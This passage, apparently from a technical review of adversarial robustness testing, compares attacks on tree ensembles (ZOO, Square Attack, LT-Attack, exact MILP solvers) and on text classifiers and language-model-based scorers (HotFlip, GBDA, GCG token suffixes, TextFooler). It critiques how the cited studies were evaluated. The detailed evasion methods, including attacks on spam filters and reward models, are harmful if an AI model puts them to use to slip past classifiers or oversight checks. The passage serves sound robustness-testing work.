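A tester who ran only ZOO on the phishing detector would conclude that XGBoost was almost immune. The gap between ZOO and Square Attack is also stable, averaging between 0.534 and 0.575 for XGBoost on each dataset over five random seeds.

Rajhans and Khawarev acknowledge that the attacks had unequal query budgets. The difference favoured ZOO, which used 20(d + 1) queries per record at each value of ε, where d is the number of features. With the 48 phishing features, ZOO used 980 queries, compared with 150 for Square Attack.

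Giving ZOO more queries didn't help on the phishing data. XGBoost's index stayed at 0.970 whether ZOO estimated the gradient for 12% of the features or all of them. In a separate test, it stayed at 0.920 whether ZOO took 20 steps or 200. Rajhans and Khawarev conclude that the failure is intrinsic to the flat surface, but they did not vary h, the setting that changed the result for the applicant earning 2,900. For that applicant, repeating the estimate a thousand times with h = 1 would still give zero. Their tests therefore rule out a shortage of queries as the cause, but not a poor choice of h.

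ZOO did better against random forests, which Rajhans and Khawarev suggest is because averaging many trees makes a forest smoother. A forest's output is also made of flat pieces, but its trees were deeper in these tests (12 levels against 6 on the first two datasets), so it probably had more splits for a small change to cross. Rajhans and Khawarev also suggest that ZOO works better on forests when there are fewer features, because the index was 0.679 on NF-ToN-IoT, which has ten. The HIKARI data don't fit this explanation, because they have 83 features and an even lower index of 0.654.

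HopSkipJump's results probably understate what it can do. It ran for eight rounds with 20 random changes in each, on 120 records instead of 300. In *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020), the same attack used between 100 and 632 queries per round.

A defence can appear to strengthen a model when tested with one attack and weaken it when tested with another. Rajhans and Khawarev retrained the phishing detector with examples from Square Attack. XGBoost's index rose from 0.372 to 0.755 under Square Attack but fell from 0.977 to 0.928 under ZOO.

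### Could a real web address have these features?

Rajhans and Khawarev say that Square Attack reveals XGBoost's "genuine vulnerability". For the phishing detector, the vulnerability is genuine only if the altered rows could describe real pages.

The study describes the 48 features as binary or ternary. A binary feature that equals 1 for half of all addresses has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the largest budget, 0.3 standard deviations, can move a 0 only to 0.15. Switching it to 1 takes two standard deviations, and more if one value is rarer than the other. If a ternary feature takes the values −1, 0 and 1, the next value is at least one standard deviation away. None of the study's budgets is therefore large enough to change such a feature to another valid value.

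Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, note that software generally splits a binary feature at 0.5, though this depends on the implementation. With that split, a shift from 0 to 0.15 would not affect the tree's prediction. If the split is just below 1 instead, the tree treats 0.98 as a 0, and a tiny shift from 1 can change the prediction. Some of the gap between XGBoost and the random forest may therefore come from where the software places its splits, which a tester can check by reading the thresholds in the trained model.

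But the study describes its data inconsistently. Rajhans and Khawarev later say that some of the phishing features take a wide range of values. If the length of a web address has a standard deviation of 25 characters, the largest budget allows a change of seven characters, which an attacker could easily make. Some of Square Attack's successes may therefore correspond to real pages, but we can't tell from the 0.362 how many.

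Rajhans and Khawarev acknowledge that Square Attack is no more realistic than ZOO, and attribute its lower scores to its greater effectiveness. They also call their results upper bounds on the difficulty of a realistic attack, but this is doubtful because, as with their PGD results, the index could be too high or too low. Rounding each altered feature to a permitted value, as AURORA does, and rerunning the detector would have given a better estimate.

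### Solving for the smallest change

Black-box attacks ignore the model's structure, but a tester who has the model can read every split. Suppose the bank extends its tree to include savings:

- It refuses anyone with an income below 3,000.
- It approves anyone with an income of at least 5,000.
- Between those incomes, it approves only applicants with savings of at least 3,000.

An applicant has an income of 2,000 and savings of 2,000. The splits divide all possible applicants into boxes, and the prediction is the same everywhere within a box. The attacker therefore needs to consider only the nearest point of each approved box:

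| Approved box | Nearest income and savings | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income at least 5,000, savings below 3,000 | 5,000 and 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Income at least 5,000, savings at least 3,000 | 5,000 and 3,000 | 3,162 |
| Income from 3,000 to 5,000, savings at least 3,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 | 1,414 |

The smallest change raises both features by 1,000. A large ensemble has too many boxes to list, so Kantchelian and colleagues express the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear conditions in which some variables must be 0 or 1. The program has four parts:

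1. Each split has a variable that equals 1 if the row satisfies its condition. These variables have to agree with each other, since an income below 3,000 is also below 5,000.
2. Each leaf, or end point of a tree, has a variable that equals 1 if the row reaches it. Exactly one leaf per tree is active, and it must match the splits along its path.
3. The values of the active leaves must add up to a wrong prediction.
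4. The solver minimises the distance. Each feature's contribution depends only on which interval it falls in, so a weighted sum of the split variables can express it.

If the solver finishes, it has found the smallest change, up to a tiny numerical tolerance. It can also enforce some of a table's rules. For the one-hot columns "rent", "own" and "mortgage", a single equation requires exactly two of the three entries to be below 0.5. A rule about a debt total would need extra variables for the amounts, because the basic program records only which interval each value falls in.

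The difficulty is computing time. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that even deciding whether an ensemble can give a particular prediction is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Their proof turns each condition of a standard logic puzzle into a tree that outputs 1 if the condition holds and a large negative number if it doesn't. The trees' total is positive only if every condition holds, so finding an input that makes it positive solves the puzzle.

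In practice, the solver could handle ordinary models. Kantchelian and colleagues used it on 100 images of handwritten 2s and 6s and found that smaller changes could fool boosted trees and random forests than any other type of model they tested. The comparison slightly favors the neural network, because the gradient attack on it may have missed the smallest changes that would fool it. But the trees also did worse than linear models, for which the solver found the smallest changes exactly.

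They then trained a boosted model on more than 11 million altered images. The solver was still running on this model after a day, so they limited it to an hour per image and reported the smallest change it had found, though a smaller one may exist. This defence made the model harder to fool when the attacker could change only a few pixels, but easier to fool with small changes spread over many pixels.

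### Moving from leaf to leaf

LT-Attack, by Zhang and colleagues, gives up the guarantee to run faster. It represents each row by the leaf that row reaches in each tree. Starting from altered rows that the model already misclassifies, it changes the leaf in one tree at a time and moves to the row closest to the original that the model still misclassifies. It checks that the boxes for all the leaves overlap, since otherwise no single row could reach all of them.

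On the bank's extended tree, LT-Attack can succeed where HopSkipJump gets stuck. Suppose HopSkipJump has reached an income of 5,000 and savings of 2,000. Around this point, small changes in income affect the decision but small changes in savings don't, so the attack doesn't raise savings. To reach the better solution along the boundary, it would first have to move further from the original applicant. LT-Attack can jump directly to the leaf for middle incomes and high savings, where the point nearest the applicant has an income of 3,000 and savings of 3,000.

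LT-Attack can also get stuck. Suppose one tree raises the score for an income of 5,000, another raises it for an income of 3,000 combined with savings of 3,000, and either increase is enough for approval. Moving from the first increase to the second then requires two leaves to change at once. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by using 20 random starting points and making random changes whenever the search stops improving.

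The comparison of attacks used boosted trees, with every feature scaled to between 0 and 1. Cube is a random search that, like Square Attack, moves features by the full L∞ budget. The distances are the average L∞ changes needed to fool the model.

| Dataset | HopSkipJump | Cube | LT-Attack | Exact solver | LT-Attack time | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-cancer | 0.256 | 0.530 | 0.235 | 0.222 | 0.001 s | 0.013 s |
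| Diabetes | 0.078 | 0.080 | 0.059 | 0.056 | 0.002 s | 0.084 s |
| Covtype | 0.074 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.038 s | 10 min |
| HIGGS | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.036 s | 52 min |
| MNIST | 0.117 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 0.014 | 0.237 s | 375 s |

On MNIST, HopSkipJump's changes were more than eight times as large as necessary, Cube's were four times as large, and LT-Attack's were twice as large. On the four tabular datasets, LT-Attack's changes were within 15% of the minimum.

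Rajhans and Khawarev recommend Square Attack as the main test for tree ensembles. That makes sense for an attacker who sees only the model's scores. A tester who has the model can use LT-Attack or the exact solver, but Rajhans and Khawarev ran neither. LT-Attack does not enforce a table's constraints, so some of the small distances above may be to impossible rows.

### Reusing work across records

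Testers usually attack thousands of records, and starting each search from scratch repeats a lot of work. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) noticed that adversarial examples for a given ensemble tend to change the same few features. On two datasets, fewer than 10% of the features were changed in more than 5% of the examples.

Their method first attacks a small set of records and counts which features change. For later records, it holds the other features fixed and removes every branch that the record can no longer reach. The solver then works on much smaller trees. Any adversarial example it finds also fools the full model, because the removed branches play no part in the prediction.

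A failed search on the smaller trees doesn't prove that the full model has no adversarial example. If the method held the bank applicant's savings at 2,000, it would remove the branch for savings of at least 3,000. With an L∞ budget of 1,500, the search would then find no adversarial example, even though raising both features by 1,000 would work. The method's "mixed" version therefore searches the full model if the first search fails or runs out of time.

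Cascioli and colleagues report an average speed-up of 7.7 times and a maximum of 35 times. They tested the method with the exact solver and with Veritas, a faster search that combines compatible leaves. Removing branches could also enforce fixed features. If an applicant can't change her age, the branches for other ages can be removed, and a complete search that finds nothing would then show that no allowed attack exists within the budget.

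### Borrowing a gradient from another model

An attacker can also get around a tree's lack of usable gradients by crafting examples on a neural network surrogate. Zaman and Shahzad (2026) argue in *SHIELD-IDS* that these examples don't transfer reliably to trees. They add XGBoost and another boosted tree model to an intrusion detector, partly because these models' gradients are zero almost everywhere.

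Their tests provide little support for this. They ran FGSM on a neural network and ZOO on a random forest, but didn't report how the two boosted models performed on altered records. The full defence, which also filters inputs and takes a vote among six models, reached 84.5% accuracy under attack. A support vector machine with no defence scored 86.5%, and its precision and F1 score match those of a model that gives every record the same label.

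*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* tested transfer by using CAA to attack several models and submitting the altered records to the others. The table shows a random forest's accuracy on the class under attack.

| Source of the altered records | Loans | Phishing | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.6% | 95.9% | 49.3% |
| Direct CAA on the forest | 27.5% | 48.3% | 11.0% |
| RLN | 7.8% | 76.3% | 46.9% |
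| VIME | 6.5% | 80.5% | 42.6% |
| TabNet | 28.1% | 87.5% | 11.9% |
| STG | 55.4% | 78.4% | 47.2% |
| XGBoost | 39.2% | 78.8% | 33.6% |
| TabICL | 34.8% | 86.5% | 27.7% |

On the loan data, the forest's accuracy was 7.8% on examples made by attacking the neural network RLN, compared with 27.5% under direct attack. The budget and constraints apply to the row, not the model, so examples that are valid against RLN are also valid against the forest. The direct attack must therefore have missed a valid adversarial example for at least 19.7% of the records.

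A tree has no gradient for CAPGD to use, so running CAA directly on the forest is effectively just MOEVA's search. Like a very confident network, a forest may give many nearby records exactly the same probability, which gives MOEVA little guidance. RLN's output is smooth, and its gradient probably led to changes that MOEVA didn't find in 100 generations.

Some of these examples may also transfer because the altered applicant really is a safer borrower, which the study didn't check.

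Transfer was much weaker elsewhere. On the phishing data, the forest kept 76.3% accuracy against RLN's examples, compared with 48.3% under direct attack. On the patient data, RLN's examples hardly affected the forest, although TabNet's worked almost as well as the direct attack. On the loan data, STG was a poor surrogate and also a difficult target. RLN's examples lowered its accuracy only from 66.0% to 63.7%.

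On loans, the best surrogate only matched direct attack, leaving XGBoost at 10.2% compared with 10.3%. On phishing, direct attack left XGBoost at 16.3%, while the best surrogate, TabTransformer, left it at 46.6%. Using another tree model, a random forest, as the surrogate also did worse than direct attack. It left XGBoost at 63.0% on phishing and at 72.3% on the patient data, where direct attack reached 35.7%.

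## Using gradients to change words and characters

Unlike a decision tree, a neural text classifier has a useful gradient, but the gradient describes continuous changes, and text consists of discrete symbols. A gradient attack on text therefore needs a way to turn a direction in continuous space into a different word or character.

### From text to embeddings

A text classifier first splits its input into tokens, which can be characters, whole words or pieces of words. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, often of 30,000 entries or more. A table then converts each number into an embedding, a vector that represents the token. The remaining layers work only with the embeddings.

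The layers that process a text model's token embeddings are smooth, so an attacker can compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every embedding, just as for pixels. But the loss has no derivative with respect to the choice of token, because tokens are discrete. There is no token between 4,711 and 4,712, and the two may be unrelated words.

One-hot encoding doesn't solve this. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) point out in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* that a one-hot vector can't change by a tiny amount and remain one-hot. A vector with 0.99 for "good" and 0.01 for "awful" doesn't represent a word, just as (0.7, 0.3, 0.3) didn't represent a housing category.

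### When rounding restores the original word

Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose the current word has the embedding (0.2, 0.1) and the gradient of the loss there is (1, −2). The attacker can replace the word with A, with embedding (0.9, −0.4), or B, with embedding (0.1, −0.2).

An FGSM step of 0.2 raises the first entry and lowers the second, giving (0.4, −0.1). To first order, the loss rises by 0.2 × (1 + 2) = 0.6. But no word has this embedding, so the attacker must round to the nearest word. The original word is 0.28 away, B is 0.32 away and A is 0.58 away, so rounding restores the original word.

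A longer step gives unpredictable results. A step of 0.3 reaches (0.5, −0.2), which rounds to B, while a step of 0.4 reaches (0.6, −0.3), which rounds to A. The result depends on how the words are spaced, and the nearest word may not be the one that raises the loss most.

### HotFlip: scoring real replacements

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, avoid rounding by starting from the available replacements and using the gradient to compare them. Each replacement gets the score

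(new embedding − current embedding) · gradient

For A, this is (0.7, −0.5) · (1, −2) = 0.7 + 1.0 = 1.7. For B, it is (−0.1, −0.3) · (1, −2) = −0.1 + 0.6 = 0.5. HotFlip therefore selects A.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) gives the score in this form and uses HotFlip to alter a model's written reasoning so that another model learns less from it. Ebrahimi and colleagues instead use the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector. That gradient has one entry per word, the dot product of the word's embedding and the embedding gradient: 0 for the current word, 1.7 for A and 0.5 for B. Subtracting the current word's entry gives the same scores. One gradient computation is enough to score every replacement at every position. Some attacks, such as A2T in *WADBERT* (2026), use gradients only to decide which words to change first.

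The score assumes that the loss keeps rising at the same rate up to the new word. This is riskier for A, which is 0.86 away from the current word, than for B, which is 0.32 away. Suppose the loss levels off, and the true rise is less than the estimate by twice the squared distance. The true rise is 1.7 − 1.48 = 0.22 for A and 0.5 − 0.20 = 0.30 for B, so B is the better choice. Later attacks therefore often use the scores only to make a shortlist, then run each shortlisted text through the model and keep the one with the highest actual loss.

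To make several changes, HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partly altered texts and extends the most promising ones. It recomputes the gradient after each change because the best next change depends on the earlier ones. For an article of 200 characters, an alphabet of 70, a beam of ten texts and a limit of 20 changes, HotFlip needs about 200 gradient computations. Testing every possible change on the model itself would take about 2.8 million runs.

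HotFlip can also insert and delete characters by treating each operation as a series of replacements. To turn "past" into "pas!t", it replaces the "t" with "!" and the empty space after it with "t". Longer series would tend to score higher just because they change more positions, so HotFlip divides the score by √(2N), where N is the number of replacements.

### Characters and words

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a character-level classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. They let it change up to 10% of an article's characters, but only if the resulting word was not in the vocabulary, so it could change "mood" to "mooP" but not to "moon". After that one-letter change, the classifier switched its label for an article about Soweto from "World" to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence.

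The attack made the classifier err with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of articles. When the required confidence was 50%, it changed only 4.18% of the characters on average. Most readers can still understand a text with a few misspellings, so these changes seldom alter the correct answer.

Replacing whole words is more likely to change a text's meaning than replacing characters. If "good" becomes "bad" in a film review, the classifier should change its prediction. For a word-based sentiment classifier, Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore required the old and new words to be the same part of speech and to have embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also didn't allow very common words to be replaced, or a word to be swapped for another form of itself.

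With one or two changes per review, the attack produced only 41 adversarial examples, or 2% of the reviews the classifier had got right. One of them replaced "pleasing" with "satisfying" in "an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort".

The 2% doesn't show that word-based classifiers are more robust than character-based ones, because the two experiments used different models, datasets and limits, and the strict rules on replacements left HotFlip few words to try. The similarity rule is also imperfect, because words with opposite meanings can have similar embeddings. Miyato and colleagues found "bad" among the ten nearest neighbours of "good" in an ordinarily trained model, probably because they appear in the same kinds of sentence.

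### Replacing a word with a probability distribution

Another approach makes the choice of word continuous during the search and returns to real words at the end. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) proposed an early probabilistic method for text. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) developed the idea into GBDA, an attack on transformers, the type of network behind most current language models.

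Like PCAA, the probabilistic attack on table categories, GBDA works with probabilities, here one for each token in the vocabulary at every position in the text. Suppose the probabilities at one position are 0.6 for the current word, 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B. The model's input there is the weighted average of the three embeddings:

0.6 × (0.2, 0.1) + 0.3 × (0.9, −0.4) + 0.1 × (0.1, −0.2) = (0.40, −0.08)

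This is almost the same point FGSM reached, and it isn't a word either, but GBDA can sample a real word from the probabilities instead of rounding to the nearest one.

Optimizing the average directly could produce a mixture that fools the model although none of its words does. GBDA reduces this risk with Gumbel-softmax sampling, which produces inputs closer to single words:

1. It takes the logarithm of each probability, here −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30.
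2. It adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution. If the noise is 0.2, 1.5 and 0.1, the sums are −0.31, 0.30 and −2.20.
3. It divides the sums by a temperature T and turns the results back into probabilities with the softmax function.

Choosing the largest sum, here A, would be the same as drawing a word with the original probabilities, but that choice has no derivative, so the softmax is used as a smooth substitute. At T = 1, it gives a mixture of about 0.33, 0.61 and 0.05, while at T = 0.1, A gets 99.8%.

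A lower temperature brings the input closer to real text but makes the gradient less useful, because most small changes to the probabilities then have almost no effect. *Guided Discrete Diffusion for Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2025) describes a compromise that runs the model on the single chosen word but computes the gradient as if the input were the mixture of words.

### Keeping the text fluent and similar

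GBDA minimises the sum of three terms. The first is a version of the Carlini-Wagner loss that falls to zero once a wrong class scores higher than the correct one by a set margin. The second is a fluency penalty, which uses a language model to measure how unlikely each token is given the tokens before it. The third is a similarity penalty based on BERTScore, which matches each token of the original with the closest token in the new text by comparing embeddings that reflect the surrounding words. BERTScore gives rarer words more weight.

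The fluency penalty visibly changes GBDA's output. In a news item about Turkey's talks with the European Union, GBDA without the penalty changed "The European Commission" to "Thecom Commission". With the penalty, it wrote "The eurozone Union", which at least uses real words.

As in CPGD, penalties make bad changes less likely but can't rule them out. The same altered news item describes accession talks with Barcelona instead of Turkey. In another of Guo and colleagues' examples, the task is to classify whether one sentence follows from another. The first says that pesticide levels should not exceed official limits where these are available. The second says there is "no assigned value" for the maximum level, and the correct answer is that they contradict each other. GBDA changed "no" to "varying", and the model then predicted that the second sentence follows from the first, which may be a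 better answer than contradiction for the altered text.

### What happened when GBDA returned to real words

The table shows the accuracy of BERT, a widely used transformer, on news topics (AG News), business reviews (Yelp) and film reviews (IMDB). Guo and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset. They ran GBDA on BERT directly and also tested BERT on texts they had optimised against another model, GPT-2. Similarity is the cosine between sentence embeddings of the original and altered texts, with a maximum of 1.

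| Dataset | No attack | Direct attack | Similarity | Texts made on GPT-2 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 95.1% | 2.5% | 0.82 | 8.8% | 0.69 |
| Yelp | 97.3% | 4.7% | 0.92 | 2.6% | 0.83 |
| IMDB | 93.0% | 3.0% | 0.92 | 8.5% | 0.92 |

All these results use real tokens, but some texts drawn from a successful distribution don't fool the model. In the direct attack, Guo and colleagues therefore drew up to 100 texts per input and stopped at the first success. If each draw had a 5% chance of success, at least one in 100 would succeed 99.4% of the time, so the low accuracies don't show that a typical draw is adversarial. A tester who reports this kind of attack should state how many draws it made per input.

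On Yelp, the texts made on GPT-2 worked better than the direct attack, but the comparison was unequal because the indirect attack allowed up to 1,000 draws per text and its altered reviews were less similar to the originals. The direct attack might have closed the gap with more draws or a weaker similarity penalty, so this result is less reliable evidence than usual that the direct attack was weak.

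Converting tokens to text can cause a further mismatch. GBDA might choose the tokens "jui" and "cy", which spell "juicy", but the classifier's software might split that word into "juic" and "y". The model then receives different embeddings from those the attack tested. Guo and colleagues found that this affected about 2% of tokens and rarely made an attack fail. They split the text again before computing the accuracies above, and other testers should do the same.

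GBDA can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them. It also has to adjust a probability for every vocabulary entry at every position, or about six million probabilities for a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000. Guo and colleagues report that it takes about 20 seconds per example, similar to a search attack.

### How far a linear estimate reaches

In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) measured how well gradients predict the effect of larger changes. They attacked FinBERT, which labels financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral. They represented each sentence as mixtures of tokens, moved the mixtures in the direction that should harm the prediction most, and compared the estimated effect with the actual one. They measured the size of a change with Sentence-BERT, a separate model that gives sentences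 with similar meanings similar embeddings.

The estimate was accurate up to a distance of about 0.03. Beyond that, it kept growing while the actual effect levelled off. Real rewordings are much larger changes. Every paraphrase that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari generated was at least about 0.25 from its original sentence, roughly eight times the distance up to which the estimate was accurate.

This accuracy was measured starting from a mixture of tokens in which the original token had only about 42% of the probability at each position. A mixture with 99.994% on the original token was almost identical to real text, but its derivative was too small for the test. The 0.03 figure may therefore not apply exactly to unaltered sentences.

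A second experiment compared predicted and actual label changes for 185 sentences, usually with about 35 paraphrases each. A linear model fitted to the paraphrases predicted that an attacker could change the label of about 97% of the sentences, but running all the paraphrases through FinBERT changed the label of only 39%.

The true figure is hard to infer from these two. The linear model overestimates the effect of large changes and allows combinations of paraphrases that may not correspond to any sentence. But 35 paraphrases are a small sample of the ways to reword a sentence. The share rose from 11% with four paraphrases per sentence to 31% with 25, so a longer search would probably have raised it further. A tester should report the 39% as a lower bound on vulnerability, provided that the paraphrases keep the original sentiment, and treat the 97% only as a reason to search further.

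### Training on embeddings that match no word

Invented embeddings are useful for training, where the input doesn't have to be real text. Miyato and colleagues added a small perturbation to the embeddings of each training text, in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and trained the model to classify the result correctly. A perturbation of length 0.2 moves the word at (0.2, 0.1) to about (0.29, −0.08).

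The model could make such perturbations harmless by learning very large embeddings. If every embedding grew a hundredfold, a perturbation of size 0.2 would have little effect. Miyato and colleagues therefore rescaled the embeddings to a fixed mean and variance.

"Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification" also tests virtual adversarial training, which uses the perturbation that most changes the model's predicted probabilities. Finding this perturbation doesn't require the correct label, so the model can also train on unlabelled texts. On IMDB reviews, the method reduced the error rate on unaltered text from 7.39% to 5.91%. Random perturbations helped less than adversarial ones, since a random direction in a high-dimensional space usually has little effect on the loss.

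Miyato and colleagues propose the method only to improve ordinary accuracy, not as a defence, because the perturbed embeddings don't match any word and an attacker normally can't alter embeddings directly. To test whether it protects against real character changes, Ebrahimi and colleagues later adapted it to their news classifier and compared it with training on altered text.

| Training method | Error on unaltered text | HotFlip success rate |
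|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| Text from a black-box character attack | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Text altered by HotFlip | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on perturbed embeddings gave some protection, but training on text altered by HotFlip gave more. This comparison favours HotFlip training because HotFlip was also the test attack. The attack still succeeded 69.32% of the time against the model trained on HotFlip text. To save time, training used a weaker version of HotFlip that made all its changes after one gradient computation, while the test used the full beam search.

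### Classifiers built from large language models

Current text classifiers are often large language models with a new final layer. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested whether larger classifiers are harder to fool. They trained Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters on six classification tasks, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on four.

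The study's main attack was greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which adds ten tokens to the end of a text. Like HotFlip, GCG uses gradients to suggest replacements. It then runs the candidates through the model to choose among them. Researchers also use token gradients to test whether chat models can resist prompts designed to produce harmful answers.

Adding tokens leaves the original text intact, so the correct answer usually stays the same. Howe and colleagues checked this by hand on a sample for four of the tasks, and the design of the other two guarantees it. The added tokens can look like gibberish, which would matter if a person checked the message but matters little to a spammer who only has to get past an automatic filter.

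Larger models were not always more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was to judge whether the first word is longer than the second, size made no clear difference. Among the Qwen2.5 models, size seemed to help on film reviews and on judging harmlessness, but not on spam. Howe and colleagues used different attack strengths for different tasks, so the success rates don't show which task is hardest to attack.

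As with MOEVA, more computing time steadily raised the attack's success rate. Five rounds of adversarial training cut that rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. But for a model of any given size, whenever the defender doubled the computing time spent on adversarial training, an attacker could keep the success rate constant with less than twice the computing time. Attacks on larger models took more computing time, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders might eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues, though that extrapolates beyond the models they tested.

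The protection also depended on where the attack put its tokens. Howe and colleagues trained spam filters to resist adversarial tokens at the end of a message, then tested them with tokens inserted 90% of the way through. The larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones benefited less from the training. The training did not reliably protect any model when the tokens came at the beginning, although this test used only one training run per model. A tester who attacked only the end of each message would have overestimated the filters' robustness.

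*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) extended these tests to models that score texts. Some rank search results, and others are reward models, which score answers during the training of chat models. An attack on a search model succeeds if an altered irrelevant passage ranks first. An attack on a reward model succeeds if an altered version of the worse answer outscores the better one. Both criteria are easy to check automatically, but they assume the altered text is still irrelevant or worse. Token swaps could in principle add words that make a passage relevant to the search.

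Tamber and colleagues' HotFlip attack keeps up to 16 altered texts and tries 16 new versions of each, so the model scores up to 256 candidates per step. The attack can run for 512 steps, which allows about 131,000 candidates per text. They found that attacks with smaller budgets can make models look more robust than they are.

They report the success rate and the average number of steps, but count each failed attack as 512 steps. If half the attacks succeed after ten steps and the other half fail, the average is 261, even though every successful attack took only ten. The average therefore needs to be read together with the success rate.

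Tamber and colleagues also trained the models to resist attacks. HotFlip training penalizes the model whenever a token swap raises a text's score. The penalty is the square of the increase, so a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 gives 0.5² = 0.25. If the score falls, the penalty is zero. Other training methods used perturbed embeddings, simple spelling and word changes, or inserted sentences.

Training a model to resist one kind of attack often failed to protect it against others. Training on token swaps or perturbed embeddings left models vulnerable to inserted text. Combining the methods protected models better than using one alone, sometimes even against the attack that the single method was designed to stop.

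## Attacking text classifiers by searching over substitutions

An attacker who can't compute gradients can still change a word, query the classifier and check whether the score of the correct label falls. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, present a software library that builds such attacks from four parts:

- The goal defines success. For a classifier, it is usually any wrong label. For a translation system, it can be a translation that shares no words with the original one.
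- The transformations are the changes the attack may try, such as replacing a word with a synonym.
- The constraints rule out some of those changes, for example if the new word is a different part of speech.
- The search method determines which changes to try and in what order.

*Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses the same four parts to survey attacks that change tokens. The table compares TextAttack's versions of six well-known attacks, all of which count any wrong label as a success.

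| Attack | Transformations | Main constraints | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Words with similar embeddings | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity | Greedy, most important words first |
| BAE | Words that BERT predicts for a blank | Part of speech, sentence similarity | Greedy, most important words first |
| BERT-Attack | Words that BERT predicts | Sentence similarity, at most 40% of words changed | Greedy, most important words first |
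| DeepWordBug | Misspellings | At most 30 character edits | Greedy, most important words first |
| Alzantot's attack | Words with similar embeddings | Word similarity, fluency, at most 20% of words changed | Genetic algorithm |
| HotFlip (words) | Words chosen by gradient | Word similarity, part of speech, at most two words changed | Beam search |

These differences make it hard to compare attacks by their success rates. Morris and colleagues trained a small sentiment classifier that was right on 77.30% of unaltered sentences. Its accuracy fell to 64.57% under HotFlip and 2.23% under TextFooler. HotFlip used the model's gradient but could change only two words per sentence, while TextFooler had no such limit.

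### TextFooler on one film review

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a score-based attack. One of the film reviews it was used to attack reads: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The review and its final altered version are real, but the scores and rejected words below are made up.

Suppose the classifier gives the review a 0.90 probability of being negative. TextFooler deletes each of the 12 words in turn and queries the classifier:

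| Deleted word | Probability of negative | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| contrived | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| totally | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| situations | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| any other word | 0.80 or more | 0.10 or less |

TextFooler measures a word's importance by deleting it and recording how much the correct label's probability falls. If the deletion flips the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability. Deleting "contrived" flips the label from "negative" to "positive", lowering the probability of "negative" by 0.45 and raising that of "positive" by 0.45, so the word's importance is 0.90.

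After removing very common words such as "the" from the ranking, TextFooler starts with "contrived":

1. It lists up to 50 words whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of "contrived".
2. It drops any that are a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining word into the review and drops those that change the sentence too much, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns sentences into vectors.
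4. It queries the classifier with the texts that are left.

Suppose "engineered", "fabricated" and "staged" remain as candidates, and they give the original label probabilities of 0.71, 0.75 and 0.80. None flips the label, so TextFooler keeps "engineered", which gives the lowest probability. It then replaces "totally" with "fully", the best of three more candidates, which lowers the probability to 0.58.

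For "situations", the candidates are "circumstances" (0.47), "scenarios" (0.44) and "conditions" (0.52). The first two flip the label. TextFooler picks "circumstances" because it keeps the sentence more similar to the original, even though "scenarios" lowers the probability further. This produces the sentence that Jin and colleagues report: "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality."

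The attack took 22 queries: one for the original, 12 for the deletions and nine for the candidates. Steps 1 to 3 don't query the classifier. Real attacks usually test more candidates. TextFooler averaged 126 queries for reviews of about 20 words when attacking the type of network that misclassified this review.

In 2019, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words. On fake-news detection, it cut accuracy from 97.8% to 19.3%, using an average of 4,403 queries per article. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make real articles look fake, but much harder to make fake articles look real, as a forger would want to do.

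TextFooler can run with different settings. TextAttack's version lowers the minimum word similarity from 0.7 to 0.5 and skips the sentence check for texts of fewer than 15 words, so it would not apply that check to our 12-word review. Both versions compare each new text with the previous altered text instead of the original, so several small changes can add up to a large one. Testers should therefore report the settings with any TextFooler result.

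### Where the replacement words come from

The simplest source of substitutes is a dictionary. WordNet lists synonyms, and HowNet describes words by their basic units of meaning, so an attack can look for words that share those units.

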